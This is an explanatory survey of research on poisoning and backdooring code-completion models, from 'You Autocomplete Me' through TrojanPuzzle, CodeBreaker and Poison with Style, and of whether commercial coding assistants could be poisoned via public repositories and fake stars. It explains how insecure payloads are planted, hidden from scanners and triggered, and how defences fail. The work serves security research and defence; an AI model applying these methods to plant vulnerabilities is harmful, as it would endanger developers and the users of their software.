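# Eran Tromer's Work on Poisoned Code Models and Its Influence on AI Supply-Chain Security

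## What did "You Autocomplete Me" show about code-completion models?

Code completion is a code editor feature that suggests how to continue a line of code as the programmer types. Older versions relied on static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, to determine what kind of object a variable holds and list everything the language would allow next. That list can be very long, and most of it is irrelevant. Around 2019, products such as Deep TabNine and Microsoft's IntelliCode added language models, which assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. Trained on a large body of existing code, these models learn which continuations programmers choose and put the most likely ones at the top of the list.

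Code-completion models are trained mostly on open-source code from thousands of public projects ("repositories") on sites such as GitHub, where anybody can publish. This makes data poisoning possible, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change what the model later does. In model poisoning, the attacker instead alters the trained model before it reaches users, usually by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on files crafted for the purpose.

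*You Autocomplete Me*, by Roei Schuster, Congzheng Song, Eran Tromer and Vitaly Shmatikov, showed that both kinds of poisoning work on code-completion models. A programmer using a poisoned model sees ordinary suggestions, except at a few security-sensitive spots, where the top suggestion is a well-known mistake. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021. Tromer, a professor at Boston University and a founding scientist of the cryptocurrency Zcash, works mainly on cryptography and on how real computers leak secrets, and lists machine learning security among his other interests.

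### The attacker's position

The attacker wants a developer to accept an insecure line of code. Model poisoning requires access to the model at some point between its training and its arrival in the editor, such as control of the plugin that hosts it or of the cloud server that trains it. Schuster and colleagues explain that an attack is easier to hide in a model's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, than in the plugin's source code. Open-source projects record who added each line of code, and other developers review it, but nobody reviews weights line by line, and projects typically keep no record of how they changed.

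Data poisoning requires much less of the attacker. She puts crafted files into a public repository, perhaps pays to make it more popular, and waits for a model's developers to collect it. She has no other access to the training and does not need to know the model's exact design. She needs only rough facts, such as whether the model takes comments into account, which she can learn by trying the product.

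The attack in "You Autocomplete Me" was new because the attacker does not need to control the model's input. Two other groups were studying backdoors in code models at the same time, and in their attacks the attacker also modifies the input. That is realistic for someone trying to get malware past a detector, since they write the file being inspected. But an attacker who controls the input may not need poisoning, because small, carefully chosen changes to it (adversarial examples) can fool a clean model. In code completion, the input is someone else's unfinished code, which the attacker cannot change. Schuster and colleagues therefore describe theirs as the first attack on code models for which poisoning is necessary.

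On their conference slides, Schuster and colleagues decline to call the attack a backdoor because the attacker doesn't alter the input to trigger it. But a poisoned completion model does have a backdoor in the broader sense of hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, and here the trigger is something developers type anyway.

### Three insecure suggestions

The payload, which the paper calls the "bait", is the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to suggest. It has to look plausible where it appears and do real damage if a developer accepts it. "You Autocomplete Me" tested three baits.

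A block cipher such as AES encrypts data in blocks of fixed size, and the programmer must choose a mode that determines how it treats successive blocks. ECB (electronic codebook) mode encrypts each block separately and in the same way, so identical blocks of plaintext become identical blocks of ciphertext, and an eavesdropper can see where a message repeats itself without breaking the cipher. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the use of ECB for confidential information as a severe vulnerability in its *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A*, and proposed retiring it as a confidentiality mode in the 2024 draft of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*. The safer choice in the paper's examples is CBC (cipher block chaining), which mixes in a starting value so that repeated blocks no longer show. CBC is only relatively secure because,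 as NIST notes, someone who tampers with the ciphertext can change the plaintext in predictable ways.

SSLv3 is an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections. An attacker who intercepts an SSLv3 connection can steal login details and other secrets. *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015) is the internet standard that forbids its use. SSLv3 makes a good payload because the Python option that selects it, PROTOCOL_SSLv3, differs by one character from the most common option, PROTOCOL_SSLv23. Despite its name, PROTOCOL_SSLv23 excludes both SSLv2 and SSLv3.

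The last payload is the number of hash rounds in password-based encryption, which turns a password into a key by running a hash function many times. The repetition adds little work for the legitimate user but multiplies the work of anyone guessing passwords from a dictionary. "You Autocomplete Me" cites a recommended minimum of 1,000 rounds, while Schuster and colleagues' slides show the poisoned model suggesting one.

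Programmers already make all three mistakes on their own. This helps the attacker because the suggestion looks familiar, and even a clean model sometimes includes it lower in its list of suggestions.

### How the attack works

The attacker first chooses the payload and, if she wants to affect only certain users, a secure alternative, such as CBC when the payload is ECB. She then needs triggers, the contexts in which the poisoned model should suggest the payload. She searches a large collection of public code for lines where developers make the relevant choice, such as setting an encryption mode, and derives the triggers from those lines.

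An untargeted attack is meant for every user, so the attacker can start building the poison files right away. A targeted attack is meant for a particular group, such as the developers of one repository, so the attacker must first find text that identifies their code. Schuster and colleagues look for text that occurs in many of the target's files and rarely elsewhere, such as a copyright notice, the name of an in-house module or a developer's email address. The text must be near the top of the file because these models read only the code before the cursor. Their procedure collects names and short snippets from the first 15% of each of the target's files and discards any that also occur in a random sample of other people's files. It then repeatedly selects the name or snippet that occurs in the most target files not yet covered by earlier selections.

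A few features are often enough to identify most of a project's files. In Sugar Tensor, an add-on to the machine learning library TensorFlow, one feature covers 92% of the files. In vj4, a platform for programming contests, two module names cover 77%. Other projects are harder to identify. In a test of more than 200 repositories, three features covered over half of the files in 60% of the repositories when comments could be used as features, and in 50% when they could not.

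Next come the poison files. The attacker takes ordinary files from public code and inserts lines into copies of them. The bad examples, B, contain a trigger completed with the payload, and in a targeted attack they also contain one of the target's identifying features. The good examples, G, contain a trigger completed with the secure alternative and no identifying feature. From the contrast the model can learn a rule: insecure when this text is present, secure otherwise. The unrelated examples, U, use the same code module for other purposes, so that the model does not start proposing ECB wherever the encryption module comes up. For the ECB and SSLv3 payloads the poisoning set P is then, in the standard recipe:

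P = B ∪ U (untargeted)

P = B ∪ G ∪ U (targeted)

The password payload does not need U because it is a plain number, not part of a module. All the files must be valid Python, or a simple check would catch them, but they do not have to work because nobody will run them.

In data poisoning, the attacker adds the poisoning set P to a repository that the developers train their model on. In model poisoning, the attacker fine-tunes the trained model on P until it predicts the completions she wants.

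### One project in detail

basicRAT is a small research program for controlling a computer remotely, and it encrypts its traffic with AES in CBC mode. At the line where the code sets that mode, a completion model built on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, first gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8%. The authors then carried out a targeted model-poisoning attack. As the mark of a basicRAT file, their procedure had picked out a standard line declaring the text encoding, followed by blank space and an empty comment. This looks like nothing at all, but it is rare. Schuster and colleagues estimate that, outside basicRAT, about two files per 100,000 repositories both contain the pattern and choose an AES mode.

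After the attack the model gave ECB 100.0% and CBC 0.0%.

For everyone else the model became, if anything, safer. When it completed the choice of encryption mode in four test files from other projects, its average confidence in ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, because the good examples had taught it to prefer CBC when the mark was absent. On ordinary completions, the developer's real choice was among its first five suggestions 91.6% of the time, down from 92.6%. The attack had similar effects on its targets in two further case studies. The probability of ECB rose from 3.8% to 100% in a music downloader, and the probability of SSLv3 rose from 6.0% to 98.2% in Remi, a library for building web interfaces.

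An anonymous reviewer of the paper noticed that basicRAT and the music downloader misused cryptography in other ways even before the attack. The poisoned suggestion therefore adds a serious flaw to code that already had flaws.

### The larger experiments

For a broader test, Schuster and colleagues took 3,400 popular Python repositories, trained on 2,800 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. They attacked two models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The GPT-2 model reads code as plain text. Pythia, which had served as an IntelliCode extension, is an older type of neural network that reads code as a tree of its grammatical parts and ignores comments. Most attacks used 800 bad examples, plus 800 good and 800 unrelated ones when the attack required them. Targeted data poisoning of GPT-2 used 3,000 bad and 3,000 good examples. The researchers counted about 150 experiments in the whole study.

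The table gives the share of test files in which the payload was the model's first suggestion after the attack. For the clean models, the share was always below 4%. In cells with two figures, the first is for the target's files and the second is for other people's.

| Model and payload | Model poisoning, untargeted | Model poisoning, targeted | Data poisoning, untargeted | Data poisoning, targeted |
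|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100% | 73.6% / 0.3% | 100% | 49.5% / 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 93.0% | 69.6% / 0.8% | 90.5% | 46.3% / 25.0% |
| GPT-2, few iterations | 100% | 71.5% / 0.1% | 77.4% | 37.7% / 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.1% | 27.3% / 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 92.7% | 58.2% / 3.3% | 39.5% | 96.7% / 11.7% |

Untargeted data poisoning of GPT-2 worked nearly as well as tampering with the model directly. This is the most worrying result in the paper, since the attacker only needs to publish files that end up in the training set. Targeted data poisoning was less effective and less precise than targeted tampering. When the attacker could fine-tune the model, ECB was the top suggestion in 73.6% of the target's files and almost no others. When the attacker could only add files to the training data, ECB was the top suggestion in 49.5% of the target's files and 22.0%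 of other files. That spread could expose the attack, because more people would see the odd suggestion and might ask where it came from.

Data poisoning never made ECB Pythia's first suggestion, though the untargeted attack raised the share of files with ECB somewhere in the top five from 72.8% to 91.8%. "You Autocomplete Me" does not explain why Pythia resisted the attack.

The individual percentages should be read with caution because, for each architecture, a single trained model carried all the untargeted data-poisoning attacks at once, and each targeted data-poisoning figure rests on at most three repositories. That may be why targeted data poisoning of Pythia with SSLv3 reached 96.7%, well above the supposedly stronger model-poisoning attack. The results also changed between versions. In an early version of the 2020 preprint, Schuster and colleagues reported that untargeted data poisoning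 made ECB the first suggestion of GPT-2 in only 16.2% of files, against 100% in the published paper, and that SSLv3 did not gain at all. The general finding stayed the same, but the strength of a given attack evidently depends on details of the set-up.

Data poisoning did not noticeably change the models' overall accuracy. The poisoned GPT-2 models scored between 92.6% and 92.9%, compared with 92.7% for the clean one, so a company that checked only its usual benchmark would have seen nothing wrong. A narrower check could have revealed a problem. The targeted ECB attack on GPT-2 left out the unrelated examples, and the model's first guesses for other uses of the encryption module fell from 21% correct to 0%.

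### The defences

Poison files are hard to filter out by size. The files for one attack came to about 180,000 lines of code on average, and only 1.5% of repositories are that big. But those repositories supply about 42% of all the lines in the training data, so a model developer can hardly discard them, and the attacker could also spread the files over several repositories. A standard tool for detecting copied code did not help either, because it found slightly less overlap between the target's files and the poison files (42 lines on average) than between the target's files and random ones (46 lines). Schuster and colleagues expect that a repository's owner could protect it by searching the training data for the repository's identifying features. But someone would have to do this separately for every possible target, including private ones that the model's developer doesn't know about.

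"You Autocomplete Me" then tested two defences from research on image classifiers, both of which look for traces of poison inside the model. Activation clustering records the model's internal activity on each training file and sorts the files into two groups, in the hope that the poisoned ones end up together. Spectral signatures score each file by how far its internal representation lies along the main direction in which the files differ, and discard the outliers. The tests favoured both methods by letting the defender calibrate them with the attacker's own poison files. Even so, activation clustering wrongly flagged between 33.6% and 87.5% of the clean files, depending on the attack. Spectral signatures wrongly flagged between 17.8% and 89.8%, and in the worst case caught only 39% of the poison. The best single result came from using spectral signatures against the targeted SSLv3 attack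 on Pythia, which caught every poison file but also flagged 17.8% of the clean ones. A company might conceivably accept losing that many clean files if it knew an attack was under way, but the loss is far too high for a routine filter.

Fine-pruning repairs the model without changing its original training data. The defender removes mostly inactive parts of the network, here 80% of the units in the last layer, and then fine-tunes the rest on a small set of code known to be clean. This often worked very well on GPT-2. After untargeted data poisoning, it reduced the share of test files where ECB was the top suggestion from 100% to 0%, and the share for SSLv3 from 90.5% to 0.1%. It worked less well on Pythia, where the targeted SSLv3 attack still succeeded in about a third of the target's files. Fine-pruning also lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points on GPT-2 and about 7 on Pythia.

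The paper's abstract calls existing defences "largely ineffective", which slightly understates fine-pruning's success, since it removed most of the attack on the better of the two models. "You Autocomplete Me" objects to the accuracy lost in the process. Even a 2.3-point drop is about three times what model poisoning took off GPT-2's accuracy on average, and a vendor would have to accept that loss on every model, poisoned or not. Fine-pruning also requires a trustworthy set of clean code, which developers who train on public repositories lack.

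### Limits of the evidence

The models were small. GPT-2 has a little over 100 million parameters, and Schuster and colleagues trained their version in about 12 hours on one graphics card. The poison also made up a non-negligible share of the training data. The early version of the preprint gives an average of 89 files per repository, which would make a training set of roughly 250,000 files. On that estimate, 800 poison files are about 0.3% of the data, and the 6,000 files for one targeted data-poisoning attack on GPT-2 are more than 2%. The experiments do not show how many poison files it would take to influence a model trained on vastly more code.

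Each completion was a single option name or number. "You Autocomplete Me" also simulated an editor that uses static analysis to remove impossible suggestions, then rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. The poisoned model's "100%" for ECB is therefore a share of only the few options the encryption module offers. An assistant that writes whole functions can go right or wrong in many more ways.

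Schuster and colleagues made most of their test files by inserting trigger lines at random places in real code, because too few real files contain the choices they wanted to study. Outside the three case studies, they had eight natural test files. They also learned each target's identifying features from the same files on which they later tested the attack, whereas a real attacker would have to rely on an older copy of the project. They argue, reasonably, that a header or core module that appears in dozens of existing files will appear in new ones too. No developers took part, so the paper measures what the model suggests and not what people accept. To address acceptance, they cite earlier studies in which programmers took insecure code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

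The limitation that mattered most for later attackers is that the payload is visible in the training data. Hundreds of poison files contain the insecure option exactly as the model is supposed to reproduce it, so a defender who knows which option to look for can search for files that use it suspiciously often. "You Autocomplete Me" acknowledges this weakness, and successors such as TrojanPuzzle aimed to remove it.

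## How did later attacks build on it?

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues designed *TrojanPuzzle* (2024, first posted in 2023) to hide the payload from anyone who scans the training files for insecure code.

Their running example is a website built with Flask, a Python toolkit for web applications. The program creates each page by filling in a template, usually with Flask's `render_template` function, which neutralises any HTML that a visitor has typed in. A programmer can also call the template engine directly with `jinja2.Template().render()`, but this leaves the protection off by default. A visitor may then be able to plant a script that runs in other people's browsers (cross-site scripting). The attacker wants the model to suggest the direct call wherever a developer is about to render a template. This payload is several tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes),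 whereas Schuster and colleagues targeted single names and numbers.

### Hiding the payload in the training data

Aghakhani and colleagues first adapted the 2021 attack into a baseline they named SIMPLE. They took files that call `render_template`, replaced that call with the insecure one and added the results to the training data. SIMPLE omits the original attack's unrelated examples and, except in one experiment, its targeting. The static analysis tool Semgrep has a rule for this insecure call and found every SIMPLE poison file.

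A later attack, COVERT, moves the poison into a docstring, a block of explanatory text inside a Python file. Static analysis tools usually skip docstrings, which are never executed, but a language model trains on them like any other text. The attacker has to put the whole file in the docstring, because if it held only the payload, the model would learn to suggest the payload only when a developer was writing documentation. COVERT gets past the static analysis tool Semgrep, but an ordinary text search will find the payload because it still appears in full in the file.

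TrojanPuzzle therefore leaves out part of the payload, in this case the word "render". The model has to get the word from the developer's own code. Files that call `render_template` nearly always import it from Flask near the top, and the import line contains "render". Aghakhani and colleagues found such a line in 1,319 of 1,345 relevant files.

The attacker makes several copies of each poison file. In each copy, she replaces "render" with a random word, such as "Home" or "family", using the same word in the import line and in the payload. No copy contains the real payload, but the model learns from them to copy the word from that position in the import line into the call. A developer's real import line has "render" in that position, so the poisoned model copies "render" into its suggestion and completes the insecure call.

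This works only when the developer's code contains the missing piece. That was common for two of the other weaknesses in the study, unsafe file access (77 of 88 relevant files) and unsafe loading of YAML data (792 of 862). For SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query, only 93 of 249 files contained the piece TrojanPuzzle needed.

### How well the hidden versions worked

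Aghakhani and colleagues attacked two publicly released CodeGen models from the software company Salesforce, one with 350 million parameters and one with 2.7 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poison. The poison consisted of 16 copies of each of ten original files. To make test prompts, they held back 40 files for each of the four weaknesses and cut each file off just before the security-relevant line.

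The table gives attack@10, the share of prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload. The figures are averages over the four weaknesses and over one, two and three passes through the training data.

| Attack | 350M model | 350M model, twice the training files | 2.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 41.88% | 36.25% | 35.42% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 34.79% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 20.0% | 18.54% |

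Hiding the poison in docstrings barely lowered the attack's success rate. Leaving out part of the payload, as TrojanPuzzle does, halved it, though the gap narrowed with 50 suggestions per prompt, to 38.54% for TrojanPuzzle against 56.88% for SIMPLE. These figures somewhat overstate the success of all three attacks, because the researchers sampled at three levels of randomness and reported the best result. Even without poisoning, the small model produced the unsafe file access in 12.5% of its prompts when given ten tries.

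Doubling the training set by adding clean files halved the poison's share but barely changed TrojanPuzzle's success rate. In the unsafe file access test, tripling the set also left TrojanPuzzle's best result at 55%. This was an early sign that the number of poison files matters more than their share of the data.

The attacks did worst on cross-site scripting. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that the payload was too unfamiliar. It occurred seven times in the 18,310 repositories they had collected, while the unsafe file call occurred 504 times. If they are right, models most easily learn mistakes that programmers already make. More training weakened TrojanPuzzle on unsafe file access, where its attack@10 fell from 52.5% after two passes to 17.5% after ten.

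They also tried one targeted attack, using the author line that marks files in Sugar Tensor, one of the 2021 paper's example projects. After three passes, at least one of 50 suggestions contained the payload for 75% of prompts with SIMPLE and 45% with TrojanPuzzle. Every test prompt contained the author line, so the experiment did not measure how well the attack avoided affecting other users.

Fine-pruning, which had often worked well on GPT-2, only partly removed these attacks. The researchers tested it on unsafe file access, pruning 4% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers and then fine-tuning for ten passes on 10,000 clean files. Attack@10 dropped by 25 percentage points for SIMPLE and COVERT, to 55% and 52.5%, and by 30 points for TrojanPuzzle, to 25%. Three passes on clean files lowered TrojanPuzzle's rate from 55% to 37.5%, but when the researchers added ten poison files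 to the fine-tuning set, three passes did not weaken any of the attacks.

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, removed TrojanPuzzle's need for a shared word. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The attacker picks any token in the trigger, such as "txt" in a company's licence notice, and calculates the step from it to the payload's missing token, such as "file". She then fills the poison files with other pairs of tokens that are roughly the same step apart. The model learns the step and applies it to the real notice. Any phrase common in the target's files can now serve as the trigger, so the attacker can combine the 2021 paper's targeting with a hidden payload. She needs to know roughly how the model represents tokens, but she can use the representations from a similar public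 model. Rubel and colleagues found that, apart from fine-pruning, the defences they tried offered little protection.

### Hiding the flaw in the suggestion

Even when the attacker hides the poison well, a model poisoned with TrojanPuzzle still suggests an ordinary insecure call in the developer's editor, where a scanner can flag it. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) present CodeBreaker, an attack designed to overcome this weakness. They add that a model developer can defeat COVERT and TrojanPuzzle by deleting comments and docstrings before training. They also argue that TrojanPuzzle is hard to trigger because the prompt must contain the missing word. This objection is fair for SQL injection but hardly for the Flask example.

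Aghakhani and colleagues had deliberately set aside scans of the finished code, arguing that a payload need not be a security flaw. A cloud company, for example, could poison a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's, and no vulnerability scanner would flag the result. But scanning is an obvious defence against insecure code, and CodeBreaker was designed to evade it.

CodeBreaker puts the poison back into working code but disguises the vulnerability. GPT-4 rewrites the payload to do the same thing without containing the literal name or value that a scanner looks for, which the program instead computes as it runs. An automatic loop scores each rewrite by how many of three static analysis tools it evades and how little it differs from the original, then keeps the best ones and has GPT-4 generate more. The attacker then checks the results against two other tools. A second stage disguises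 the code more heavily to get past language models that review code for vulnerabilities.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the small CodeGen model on 80,000 files, including 160 poison files, for each of three weaknesses: the Flask one, web requests that skip the check of a server's identity, and servers that accept connections from any network. On average over three passes, the version built to evade static analysis produced at least one working payload in ten suggestions for 55%, 73% and 73% of the prompts, respectively. The version built to evade GPT-4 did so for 52%, 61% and 63%. Scanners could catch all of SIMPLE's suggestions, and its rates were 54%, 75% and 74%, so disguising the payload reduced the attack's success rate only a little.

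Those results depend on an artificial trigger, a particular comment that the researchers inserted into each test prompt, and an attacker can't count on a developer typing it. The first version of TrojanPuzzle had the same problem, which the January 2024 version fixed by using naturally occurring contexts instead. When Yan and colleagues repeated the Flask attack with those contexts, CodeBreaker succeeded for 38% to 41% of prompts, with 50 suggestions per prompt.

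They also tried ordinary import lines as triggers. For the unchecked web requests, the static-analysis version succeeded for only 20% of prompts, probably because hundreds of clean training files contained the same import line and taught the model to write the safe code. For the open servers, it succeeded for 68% of prompts with the import line and 62% without it. The line made little difference, presumably because any program that opens a network socket already imports that module.

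The disguises often evaded the detectors of the time. In tests on 15 vulnerabilities, every rewritten payload passed the three tools used in the loop, though CodeQL, one of two tools kept out of the loop, caught up to 38% of the rewrites for some vulnerabilities. On a separate set of 30 vulnerabilities disguised to evade GPT-4, Llama 3 missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25. Those models are now outdated, so the figures don't show what a current model would miss. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged all 20 harmless snippets that used Python's `eval` function.

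CodeBreaker also included a small user study, which the 2021 paper lacked. Ten programmers with an average of 5.7 years' experience, six of them with a background in security, wrote a small web application with a poisoned model and then a chat server with a clean one. Nine accepted at least one of the two poisoned payloads unchanged, and the tenth edited the suggestions slightly but left the flaw in. Developers evidently accept such code, at least in a laboratory exercise where they have nothing at stake. Yan and colleagues found no significant difference between participants with a security background and the rest, but with groups of six and four people they could have detected only a very large one.

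Researchers now use this family of attacks as a standard test set for defences. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested a method that traces a bad suggestion back to the training files that caused it, using attacks including SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and three versions of CodeBreaker. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tests its scanner on TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker.

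### Formatting as a trigger

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) returned to model poisoning. They argue that earlier attacks often require the attacker to insert a trigger into the developer's prompt. Their trigger is the layout of the code. Many programmers run an automatic formatter, which standardizes indentation and line breaks without changing what the program does. Of the popular Python repositories they checked, 68% enforce a particular style. The attacker fine-tunes an open model to write vulnerable code when the code before it follows one of these styles, then publishes the model on a site such as Hugging Face and advertises it as secure.

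In the first of two rounds of fine-tuning, the model trains on about 100,000 real files in five common formats to learn to tell styles apart. In the second, it trains on generated scripts in which a vulnerable function follows code formatted with a tool called Yapf, and a secure function follows unformatted code. When the researchers combined both datasets in a single round on a smaller model, the attack had no effect.

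In the headline result, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters wrote code without proper input checks in 95% of tests, using prompts generated in the same way as the training data. The rate was 90.9% on real code chosen to suit the weakness and 46.8% on randomly chosen real code. Unformatted prompts produced the flaw at most 5.8% of the time. Results for the other weaknesses varied widely. On randomly chosen real code, the attack succeeded 83.2% of the time for cross-site scripting and 1.0% for SQL injection. Because the comparison prompts had no consistent formatting, these tests do not establish that a developer who uses a different formatter would be unaffected.

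The results tables include larger losses of ordinary accuracy than the "less than a 5% drop" reported in the abstract. The five poisoned models lost between 2.5 and 11.6 percentage points on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and between 6.1 and 9.8 on MBPP, a similar benchmark. Even the model behind the 95% figure lost 5.4 points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP. Anyone who compared it with the original Qwen model could notice the difference, although they might attribute it to poor fine-tuning.

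A simple CodeQL scan can also catch the payload. Tran and colleagues counted an attack as successful when CodeQL found the vulnerability in the completed file, so a developer who ran it with the same rules would have caught every successful attack in the study. But CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, missed all the vulnerable code for three of the four weaknesses they tested it on.

*Poison with Style* dismisses the 2021 backdoor as lacking stealth, "activating whenever an encryption API was used". That describes the untargeted attack but overlooks the targeted one, which had almost no effect on other people's files when the attacker could fine-tune the model. Schuster and colleagues also did not assume access to anyone's prompts. *Poison with Style* adds a trigger with no fixed wording, which a defender cannot find by searching for a suspicious phrase. Tran and colleagues cite the 2021 attack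 but did not run it for comparison. Their baseline was a fixed-phrase backdoor from research on general-purpose language models.

The table sets the attacks from the four papers side by side.

| Attack | Where the poison sits | What triggers it | What detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 attack (SIMPLE) | Working code in training files, or the model's weights | A security-relevant choice, optionally only in the target's files | Static analysis of training files or of suggestions |
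| COVERT | Docstrings in training files | The same kind of context | Text search of training files; static analysis of suggestions |
| TrojanPuzzle | Docstrings, with part of the payload missing | A context that contains the missing part | Static analysis of suggestions |
| CodeBreaker | Disguised working code in training files | A comment, import line or coding context | Some language-model reviewers; the chosen payloads passed all five static analysis tools |
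| Poison with Style | The model's weights | The formatting of the developer's code | CodeQL on the finished code |

### Poisoning code search

Other researchers have attacked code search, in which a developer describes a task in plain language and a model ranks existing code that might do it. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave *You See What I Want You to See* the same subtitle as the 2021 paper, except that they changed the last word from "Completion" to "Search". Yan and colleagues credit them with the first backdoor attack on code search models, but note that developers could spot the triggers. A later attack, BadCode, hid its triggers in function and variable names.

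The attacker has an easier task here than in code completion, because she writes the code she wants the model to rank highly and can put the trigger in it herself.

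## Could someone poison a widely used coding assistant?

Researchers ran the attacks described so far on models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. A commercial assistant such as GitHub Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI launched in 2021, is a harder target. An outside attacker has to get poison files into the training data and past the filters that clean it. The files must then influence a model that also learns from vast amounts of ordinary text and code, and their effect must survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Finally, a developer has to accept the insecure suggestion. Experiments suggest that each step is possible, at least under favourable conditions. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, still consider it an open question whether an attacker could plant subtle code vulnerabilities that last through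 the whole process.

### Getting into the training data

The original Copilot ran on a version of OpenAI's Codex. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report collecting Codex's training data in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They kept unique Python files smaller than one megabyte, then removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. They list no requirement that a repository be popular. Most of the poison files from the 2021 attack would probably have passed these filters.

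Chen and colleagues at OpenAI knew about the risk. They cite "You Autocomplete Me" and recommend treating public data as untrusted because attackers may be able to corrupt it. They mention removing buggy or insecure code from the training data only as an idea for future work.

GitHub has since said that the OpenAI models in Copilot were trained partly on public GitHub repositories. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also lists public code as a training source and says that Anthropic and Google supply other models. An attacker who wanted to reach every Copilot user would therefore have to poison several companies' models.

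Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has also been able to train on data from people's use of Copilot. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), this applies to users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out, but not to Business and Enterprise customers. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", as ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports, but code that Copilot processes while a developer is working can become training data. In principle, this gives an attacker a second way to poison the model, by opening accounts and feeding Copilot crafted code. Whether that would work depends on how GitHub selects and filters the data.

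Popularity matters when a model's developers choose training repositories by their stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The survey *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that attackers could publish vulnerable code and inflate its popularity to get it into training datasets. Stars are for sale, often in batches of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024), He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred one repository and then did almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within short periods. They flagged 6.0 million stars and found 18,617 repositories that had probably been promoted by fake-star campaigns. At the peak, in July 2024, these made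 up 16.66% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month.

He and colleagues could not verify individual stars, so their main evidence that the method works is that 90.42% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, against 5.03% of a random sample. Most of the flagged repositories probably spread malware, and 83.90% were active for less than ten days, so anyone building a dataset would have had to download them in that time. A repository full of poison files might last longer, because it would not need malware, which gives GitHub a reason to delete a repository.

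Fake stars may not fool people very well. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, bought stars for randomly chosen repositories and found no impact on downloads. But fake stars would work better on a script that selects repositories by star count, because it uses only that number. If a company collects code as broadly as OpenAI did for Codex, the attacker doesn't need stars.

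### How much poison would it take?

Most code-poisoning experiments fine-tune an existing open model on a fairly small dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poison documents matters much more than their share of the training data. If an attacker had to match TrojanPuzzle's poison share of 0.2% in a 260-billion-token training run, they would need 520 million poison tokens, which they could hardly publish unnoticed.

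They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models more text. Each poison document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. With 250 poison documents, the attack worked on every size of model, even though the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents it failed. The documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the sum is:

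250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

A vendor is unlikely to notice so little poison from the model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* that the loss of general quality roughly follows a power of the share of poisoned data, so it shrinks as the share does. However, they measured larger shares than these.

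It is less clear that 250 files would make a model suggest insecure code. A rare trigger phrase hardly occurs in clean text, so the model isn't trained on the rest of the data to respond to it differently. Code that sets an encryption mode, by contrast, occurs in many clean files, and most of them may choose a secure mode. A larger dataset then contains more counterexamples, which probably weakened CodeBreaker's import-line trigger. Tripling the clean data did not stop TrojanPuzzle, but a commercial training run would dilute the poison far more. The constant-number result seems most relevant to targeted attacks, because their triggers include something rare.

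### Getting past the filters

Developers of language models discard much of the text they collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of an attacker's text developers would keep if she posted it as comments on other people's web pages.

They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they planted their poison in saved copies of the pages. After software had converted the pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments were still there. The researchers then applied filters for formatting, language and quality from Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset, and 5.5% of the remaining pages survived. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

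0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

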